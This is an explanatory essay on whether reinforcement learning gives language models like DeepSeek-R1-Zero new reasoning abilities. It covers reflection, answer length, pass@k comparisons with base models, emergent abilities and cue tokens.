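The answer that most excited Guo and colleagues came from a partly trained version of R1-Zero, which was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared both sides, rearranged the result, and broke off: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues call this an aha moment for themselves too, because nobody had taught the model to reconsider its work.

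The total count of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after 8,000.

These counts are hard to interpret because the answers also grew longer. When Liu and colleagues gave both models 500 MATH questions, R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, about eight times the base model's 621. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, reflective words may have been no more frequent per page at the end of training than at the start. The late rise of "wait" is more striking, though it came around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

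Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote this way before any reinforcement learning. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. To count such cases, they searched the answers for phrases like "check again", had GPT-4o-mini read them as well, and accepted only cases that both methods found. Their measure was generous, since a question counted if just one of eight answers contained any reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, so training made the behaviour more common but did not create it.

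The base model probably learned it from its training text. Guo and colleagues write that the text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, and that some web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models, though they had not added these on purpose. So although R1-Zero had no human examples in its second stage of training, it had already seen a huge number in the first.

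R1-Zero's reflection didn't reliably improve its answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit if the model reflects more often after making a mistake. Liu and colleagues also point out that reflection may have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

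R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. The more human voice that many users noticed in R1 came from a separate step, in which people rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational first-person style and DeepSeek used a language model to produce more examples like it. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### Why the answers grew longer

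Guo and colleagues treat the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as something the model learned on its own, because the reward had no term for length. This is partly right, because longer answers gave the model room for more intermediate steps, which can help according to the theory of written steps. But two human choices also affected the length.

At update 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on the model's responses from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both their length and accuracy jumped.

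The other may have been a detail in the algorithm. The common version of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer. In the kiwi example, a wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If it is 100 tokens long, each token gets −0.0058, but if it is 1,000 tokens long, each gets only −0.00058. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, which encourages the model to write more when it is wrong. Among right answers, short ones get the strongest encouragement.

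Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using each version. At first, answers grew longer under both as rewards rose. After rewards levelled off, answers kept growing under ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate.

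The lengthening was therefore partly useful and partly a side effect. Samineni and colleagues attribute the runaway growth mostly to giving every token equal credit. But Dr. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so equal credit alone doesn't explain it.

It is unclear how much of this applies to R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by its length. DeepSeek may still have used the common version in its training program, but the formula isn't enough to tell. R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters, far more than its right ones, which fits the theory. But the base model's wrong answers were longer by almost the same proportion, probably because hard questions lead to both long answers and mistakes.

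### Habits that a base model needs

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already does, its results should depend on the model it starts with. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a player can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

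The two models began with similarly low scores and received identical training, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, giving up on an approach that fails, setting smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Before the training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

They then briefly trained Llama on examples containing these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when all the examples ended in wrong answers. When the examples contained only empty or meaningless reasoning, it stayed between 30% and 35%. Llama had needed examples of how to search for a solution, whether or not the search succeeded.

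Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement from further pretraining on web pages about mathematics that they had selected and rewritten to bring out the habits. Next-token prediction can teach a model the habits if the text contains them, and the reward can then make the useful ones more frequent. In one experiment, Llama came to check its work and change course more often during reinforcement learning, but worked backwards less.

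The experiments involved one game and two small models, so R1-Zero may still have learned new habits. They do show that rewarding correct answers does not by itself turn every language model of a given size into a good reasoner. They also don't support the idea that the ability is always already present, because Llama needed another change to its weights first.

Liu and colleagues also found that an unsuitable prompt can make the gain from reinforcement learning look larger than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five mathematics tests with DeepSeek's prompt, but 33.1% when given only the question. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% with either prompt, a gain of about 32 points in the first case and 7 in the second. Much of the larger gain was recovery from the unsuitable prompt. This objection applies less to R1-Zero's gain, because the same prompt made DeepSeek's own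 base model more likely to answer questions.

It is harder to determine whether training also let R1-Zero solve problems that its base model could practically never solve, and doing so requires many attempts by both models.

### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

The word "just" in "just a next-token predictor" usually implies that the system cannot really think. Kelsey Piper argues against the phrase in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. When she typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old base model, it treated the question as part of a longer text and continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Today's chatbots answer the question because companies train them further to follow instructions and give replies people approve of. Piper concludes that they are not simply next-token predictors.

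That conclusion is right about the training, and R1-Zero is an even clearer example than hers. But she goes too far when she adds that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from this later training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so comparing it with a modern chatbot mixes the effects of further training and size. DeepSeek-V3-Base, also a base model, could already solve some AIME problems. Her point that chatbots can write deliberately surprising text proves little, because a good predictor should expect surprising text after a request for it.

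A reader commented on the article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. In this reader's view, later training only shifts the predictions, and almost all the information is in the base model. R1-Zero's figures give this some support. Even if all 5.3 million of its answers had reached the maximum length, they would have totaled about 211 billion tokens, less than 1.5% of the text used in pretraining. A right-or-wrong verdict also carries at most one bit, so the verdicts on all its answers would fit in less than a megabyte.

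But a small signal can have a large effect. AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go from the results of its own games, though each result carries very little information. The reader's use of "prediction" is also doubtful. A prediction has to be about something, and a base model's probabilities are estimates of how a text will continue, which can be checked against real texts. After RLVR, the probability that R1-Zero gives to "wait" reflects how often using the word went with a right answer, and no longer estimates how often any writer would use it.

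Scott Alexander wrote his Astral Codex Ten essay partly in response to comments like this one. He argues that even if prediction were the only training objective, the network could still do more than predict. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about descendants.

This is a good answer to the inference from "trained to predict" to "only predicts". Comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3-Base supports the same point. Both learned to predict text, so the basic objective doesn't explain the very large difference in their abilities. Alexander also claims that people are predictors in the same sense, because the brain learns by predicting its next sensations. That claim depends on a neuroscience theory that he calls only a close analogy, but his argument works without the claim.

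In the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a transcript in which a physics professor answers a student's new question. To predict the answer reliably, a model would have to work out the physics at least as well as the professor. The example shows that the next-token objective does not impose a low limit on what a model can learn, but any particular model may not have learned the physics, because it can predict most of a transcript well and still get the physics wrong.

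*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. The definitions of reasoning he collects describe it as logical, systematic thinking. He argues that a language model is a Markov process, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. The current state is the text in the model's context, and the weights determine the probabilities of the next token. Training makes these probabilities match a collection of texts, so any logic in the output is a regularity copied from the data. The model isn't guaranteed to give the same answer when someone rewords a question without changing its logic. He would call this process "inference" in the statistical sense.

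The Markov part of the argument is too weak, because being a Markov process doesn't stop a system from reasoning. Any computer with a finite memory is a Markov process if its state includes everything in that memory, even one running a program that checks proofs and never makes a logical mistake.

Højer mentions that developers now use reinforcement learning in training, but he still describes a language model as learning to give "the most likely next token given a corpus". That description is true of DeepSeek-V3-Base but not of R1-Zero. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on which he is joint first author, acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much RLVR changes this.

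The same paper contains a better argument for his side. RLVR rewards a correct answer whether or not the steps are valid, so R1-Zero could earn full reward for reaching 190 by two mistakes that cancelled out. Neither objective therefore guarantees logical consistency. If reasoning requires that guarantee, R1-Zero does not reason, but neither do people. Tversky and Kahneman, whom Højer cites on this kind of consistency, showed that people's choices change with the wording of a problem. Under a looser standard, the training objective cannot settle whether R1-Zero reasons, and researchers have to test what the model does.

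### Traces of prediction in o1

McCoy and his colleagues start from the idea that one can guess a system's weaknesses from the pressures that shaped it. In 2023 they found that language models did worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the 2023 tests on the preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

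One task was to decode a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but o1 decoded 92% of the messages correctly when they were very likely as English text and only 47% when they were very unlikely. It also did better on likely answers when reversing lists of words, decoding Pig Latin and swapping articles with the words before them. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length, and o1 usually wrote more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

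How common a task is online affected o1's accuracy less than it had affected that of earlier models. o1 scored 100% at making acronyms from the first letters of words, which people often do, and 99.9% at making them from the second letters, which people hardly ever do, though it used far more tokens on the unusual version. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, a gap in accuracy returned. For example, o1 was better at sorting words that all begin with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

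These results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning wiped out the effects of pretraining. They are weaker evidence that o1 only predicts text, because a system that only wrote likely text would have failed on nearly all the unlikely messages, and o1 got almost half right. McCoy and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training shaped the model. They suggest that the bias could enter as o1 writes each token, or as it settles on a line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible.

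They also had to assume that o1 had gone through ordinary pretraining, since OpenAI had not described it, and they had no version of the model from before the reinforcement learning. Giving the same ciphers to R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base would be a cleaner test of how much of the bias the new objective removed, because the two models share an architecture and a pretraining stage.

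## Comparing a trained model with its base over many attempts

If a reasoning model solves a problem that its base model failed, training may have added an ability, or the base model may only have been unlucky on that attempt. To tell the two apart, researchers let both models try each problem many times and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In 2025, researchers found that with enough attempts, base models often solved more problems than the reasoning models made from them.

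### How the curves cross

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are right. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average. For a whole test, the testers average the estimates over all problems.

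Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 10% of its attempts. The trained model solves one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | 34 | 50 |
| 7 | 52 | 50 |
| 32 | 97 | 50 |

The trained model is far better than the base model on a single attempt, but it falls behind at seven attempts and never gets past 50%. A crossing like this shows that training made the model unable to solve some problems. Training may still have made other problems solvable, since an average combines gains and losses. For example, if training had made two problems unsolvable and one other newly solvable, the base model would still have come out ahead given enough attempts.

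### Where real models crossed

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and versions of them that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The six tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most tests, and up to 1,024 on the two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

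The trained models scored higher than their base models at one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for high AIME scores. Both led their base models by nearly 30 points at first but still ended behind them.

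The results were similar for programming and for problems that included pictures, though those starting models had already learned to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, and missed four that its starting model had solved.

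Longer training widened the gap. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way, on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 attempt (%) | Training problems, 256 attempts (%) | New problems, 1 attempt (%) | New problems, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
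| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly makes a base model's existing solutions more likely, while the model stops finding some others. The figures support this well for models of this size and this amount of training. The evidence is thinner for their stronger claim that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already in the base models. Their own tables show that, on 500 problems from MATH, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all solved one to six more problems than the base model after 256 attempts. Those margins are too small to prove a new ability, but they don't fit the statement that base models consistently win.

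DeepSeek had used a different method, distillation, to train a Qwen model by next-token prediction on solutions written by R1. This model did beat its base at every number of attempts. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning as researchers then practised it, not from the network.

### Longer and broader training

Nvidia researchers argued in 2025 that base models keep up with trained ones only in fields they already know well. Using a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual, on many kinds of task, and changed GRPO in several ways to keep the model's attempts varied. The model they started from had already learned from R1's solutions, so it was not a true base model.

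Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models with as many as 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the eight had worked on ProRL themselves. For the second version of the model, they sorted 3,404 questions by which model solved them at least once:

| | ProRL solved it | ProRL did not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Starting model did not | 48 | 793 |

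ProRL missed 175 questions that the starting model had solved, and solved 48 that the starting model had missed. Some turnover would appear even if one model took the test twice, because a question with a very small chance of success can be solved on one run and missed on the next, but chance would not produce such a lopsided result. However, the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed only 841, so ProRL had more questions to lose than to gain. It lost 6.8% of the questions the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had missed, so the rates are much closer than the counts.

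The results also varied widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the score for one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training had made solutions the base model could already find more likely. On counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three tasks, including a one-row version of the ARC puzzles, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. Those three tasks are the best evidence that ProRL added something the base model lacked, and Wu and colleagues count them as a real but limited expansion.

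They also trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with reinforcement learning and, separately, with next-token training on worked solutions. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher at one attempt, 40.8% against 36.0%, but next-token training led by 66.9% to 55.2% at 256 attempts. In this experiment, next-token training, the older objective, did more to widen the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did more for reliability. People who think that reinforcement learning made language models a different kind of system would have expected the reverse.

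### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, but a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Varied guessing can therefore raise pass@k when k is large, and reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers less varied.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each 7-billion-weight model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 hardest problems had at least one sound solution, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the base model could guess without working, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. So guessing does not explain the base models' success on those problems, but very few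 problems were checked.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their score, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are right. They compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model on five mathematics tests. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result matters more because that competition was held after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

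Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. By GRPO's formula, sound chains have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about 1.5, and unsound ones about −0.4. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, although an unsound chain that happens to reach the right answer still gets the same reward as a sound one that does. The argument fails where a wrong method reliably gives the right answer.

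The weak point of the experiment is the judge. There were too many chains to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had a reasoning model with 8 billion weights judge each one several times, and checked some of its verdicts themselves. Repeated votes reduce random mistakes, but they don't correct any consistent preference for the tidy style that reinforcement learning tends to produce. Programming problems don't need such a judge, because code rarely passes a set of tests by luck, but the evidence from them conflicts. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook the trained ones with more attempts. Wen and colleagues cite the developers of another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, who found that it kept its lead on recent programming problems.

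### Many small steps

Training could also create an ability indirectly, by improving the simple steps that a hard problem needs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this idea with four invented rule systems, which could not have appeared in any model's training text. In one of them, each item is three letters, and combining two items adds the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, starting from A = 0 and returning to A after Z, so combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB.

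The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Before training, the models had failed some of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those previously failed problems at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was about 60%.

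The explanation is that the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises that probability to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The paper counts this improvement as a new capability because it treats the base model's chance of success as practically zero if all 128 attempts fail.

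By the same arithmetic, though, a model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but in 1,024 attempts it would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow, since Yue and colleagues, who allowed up to 1,024, might have counted many of the same problems as solvable by the base model.

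Longer problems make the case for a new ability stronger. With 20 steps, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 95% takes the whole problem from about one success in 29 billion attempts to better than one in three. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced a full solution. Training here also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had done well before.

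### Problems the model never solves

With 16 attempts per question, as in R1-Zero's training, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will produce at least one right answer only 1.6% of the time. The rest of the time, the problem gives GRPO no training signal. Reinforcement learning therefore gets the least signal from the problems that would show a new ability.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this with three rounds of training. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times, which allowed the problems to be sorted by difficulty. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, and the model learned from these by next-token prediction. Finally, the model was trained with GRPO on a range of problems,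 including enough that it could sometimes solve.

Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were. The count for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is doubtful because the total includes 86 unsolved problems for it, but its listed scores imply 53.

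There are two larger reasons for caution. First, the teacher's solutions brought in outside material, and distillation had already widened the range of problems models could solve in Yue and colleagues' tests. Cai and colleagues give no results for a model trained on those solutions alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Second, some starting scores are strangely low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. Something in the test, perhaps a tight limit on length, probably held the model back, and part of the gain may have come from overcoming that limitation.

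The four replies differ in what they changed and in how far they contradict Yue and colleagues:

| Study | What it changed | Main result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, on ProRL | Longer training on more kinds of task | 48 questions gained, 175 lost | Few questions left to gain |
| Wen and colleagues | Score counts sound reasoning as well as the answer | Lasting lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 | A small model judged the reasoning |
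| *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* | Training on single steps, testing on chains of steps | 22.6% of problems at 0 of 128 became solvable | 128 attempts can miss small chances |
| Cai and colleagues | A few teacher-written solutions before reinforcement learning | Pass@256 up 9.8 points | Gain may come from the teacher |

### When "already possible" says too little

Without a limit on the number of attempts, every solution would count as already possible for the base model. Yue and colleagues' conclusion therefore means little without a limit, which they set by using numbers of attempts that a laboratory can practically run.

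A long text can have a high average probability per token and still be very unlikely as a whole. If a base model gives each token of a particular 10,000-token proof a probability of 99%, the whole proof has a probability of 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the model would write it about twice in 10⁴⁴ attempts. This weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They showed that a base model gave high average probabilities per token to its trained version's solutions to two AIME problems, and took this as evidence that the base model was likely to write such solutions.

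The same arithmetic can mislead in the opposite direction. The trained model is just as unlikely to write any one proof word for word, because it could phrase every line differently. If 10⁴³ versions of the proof were acceptable and each had the probability above, the model would succeed in more than a fifth of its attempts. Only the total probability of all correct solutions matters, which pass@k measures.

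Pass@k can't measure that total below a certain size. If a model fails n times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 3/n. After 256 failures the upper limit is 1.2%, and after 16,384 it is about 0.02%. A chance of one in 100,000 and a chance of one in 10⁴⁴ look the same in such a test, though only the first is of practical use.

This hardly matters for easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a small base model solved all 29 of the GSM8K problems that reinforcement learning had apparently fixed, each within 64 attempts. It is therefore useful to say that the base model could already solve them, but saying the same of problems it has never solved in any test is a guess.

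### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

Researchers had argued about scores in a similar way before reasoning models existed. In 2022 some reported "emergent abilities" on tasks where small language models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Marking an answer as wrong unless every token is right hides partial progress. When they marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement with size was gradual.

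The five-step problem shows how this works, and how pass@k adds yet another picture of the same progress:

| Accuracy on each step (%) | All five steps right, 1 attempt (%) | At least one success in 128 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 27 |
| 50 | 3 | 98 |
| 70 | 17 | 100 |
| 90 | 59 | 100 |

The left column shows steady improvement. In the middle column, the ability seems to appear late and quickly. In the right column, the model had the ability by the time it got each step right half the time, and later training appears to have added nothing. Much of the disagreement over RLVR seems to come from some people relying on the measure in the middle column and others on the measure in the right.

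Later work supports the idea that gradual gains can produce jumps, but not that every jump comes from how answers are scored. In the experiment with invented rules, the product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the score gave partial credit.

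A jump in the middle column is also a real improvement for anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct, since one false step invalidates a proof. Schaeffer and colleagues addressed what had changed inside the models and whether the change was predictable, not whether the larger models were more useful.

### A conjecture from 1946

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing has many such pairs. With a spacing of one fifth, for example, two points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the best grids. This is usually stated as the conjecture that, for every δ above zero, the maximum number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

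OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its reasoning models had disproved this conjecture. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reports that the result is correct. According to 南 (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, the model combined algebraic number theory with geometry to find arrangements that beat the conjectured limit, and even a shortened version of its reasoning ran to more than 75,000 words. The same article quotes Fields medalist Timothy Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

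If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, then the base model behind this system could already have disproved the conjecture, given enough attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this, and even if it is true, it might mean little in practice. Suppose, generously, that the base model would have succeeded once in a billion attempts of about 100,000 tokens each. One success would take about 10¹⁴ tokens, roughly seven times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

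The result does not prove the opposite view either, because factors other than training could have made the difference. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thought the model succeeded because it kept going in directions that people would have abandoned, and stressed that people had also contributed to the work. Persistence depends on the token budget and the prompt as well as on the weights. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved another old conjecture, about covering networks with loops, after its users told it not to give up (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*).

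Announcements like these also leave out the failures. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI therefore chose 68 of Erdős's open problems in advance and gave five AI systems $300 of computation per problem. Their paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) and the other systems solved none. This gives a success rate for open problems under fixed conditions, but it still doesn't compare a trained model with its base.

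OpenAI's October release of mathematics came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI counted 372 results in it that settle or advance open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt. If so, most of them did not require enormous numbers of attempts. The pass@k experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and problems that people had already solved, so they are weak evidence about a system like this one. For a mathematician who wants a proof, the ability is new. We will not know how much of it came from reinforcement learning, and how much from a better base model, more computation or a better prompt, until someone gives the base model the same problems and the same budget.

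## Recovering trained reasoning by changing a few tokens

Sampling a base model hundreds of times can show that it sometimes reaches the right answer, but not why it usually fails. Two studies from October 2026 looked for the reason by changing a few tokens in the base model's answers, without changing its weights, and measuring how much of the gain from reinforcement learning this recovered. In one study, changing two tokens at the start of the answer was often enough. In the other, the opening accounted for about a third of the gain, and later choices mattered more.

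### The opening and the continuation

The probability of a whole answer splits into two parts. With q for the question, s for the first few tokens and y for everything after them,

P(s, y | q) = P(s | q) · P(y | q, s)

Reinforcement learning can therefore raise a score by making good openings more likely, by improving what the model writes after a given opening, or both. To separate these effects, researchers can insert an opening as if the model had written it and let the model continue.

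Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, did this with Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose developer, Ai2, has published its training data. They first let the model answer 500 problems from MATH freely, four times each. Its accuracy depended heavily on how an answer began:

| Start of the answer | Share of answers (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
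| Full stop and blank line | 29 | 71.6 |
| Full stop and single line break | 56 | 24.8 |
| Anything else | 15 | 45.6 |
| All answers | 100 | 41.5 |

When a single line break followed the prompt's final full stop, the model's most common next word was "Answer", usually with a result immediately after it. One problem asks how many students a school has if 834 of them, two-thirds of the school, take music. When its response began with "Answer", the model gave 1002. When a blank line and "Okay" came first, it worked through the problem for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251. The prompt had already told it to solve the problem step by step, but that instruction was often not enough to make this model do so.

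Judging by the table, the model would score about 72% if every answer began with a blank line and nothing else changed. That estimate would be too high if the model began its answers this way mainly on easy problems. But when Wang and colleagues supplied the full stop and blank line on every problem, the model scored 76.6%.

### Two tokens against reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues call an opening that brings out reasoning a cue, and they searched for cues without using any correct answers. They listed the likeliest openings of one or two tokens across 100 training problems and kept the top 20. With each opening in place, the model answered 30 problems 16 times, and they measured how much its final answers disagreed:

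H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of the 16 attempts that gave a particular answer. H is 0 if all the attempts agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. For Olmo, the opening with the lowest average H was a full stop and blank line (a single token) followed by "Okay". Its average was 0.44, compared with 1.46 with no fixed opening. For Qwen3-14B, the search chose "Alright" followed by a comma. As a check, 500 openings were tried on Olmo and the answers were marked. The chosen cue came eighth, 1.1 points below the best.

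The table compares each base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from that base, as R1-Zero was. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no cue (%) | With cue (%) | After RL (%) | Qwen3-14B, no cue (%) | With cue (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
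| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On MATH-500 the cue did as much as training for both models. On AIME 2024 it gave Olmo only about half of the gain.

The cue also made Olmo's answers longer, from about 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700, so extra computation might have explained the improvement. But some other openings doubled the length and still scored lower than using no cue, and five random pairs of tokens scored between 27% and 42%. When Wang and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same length, the cue helped at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Taking the most common of nine answers without the cue could match one cued answer, but it used 6.7 times as many tokens.

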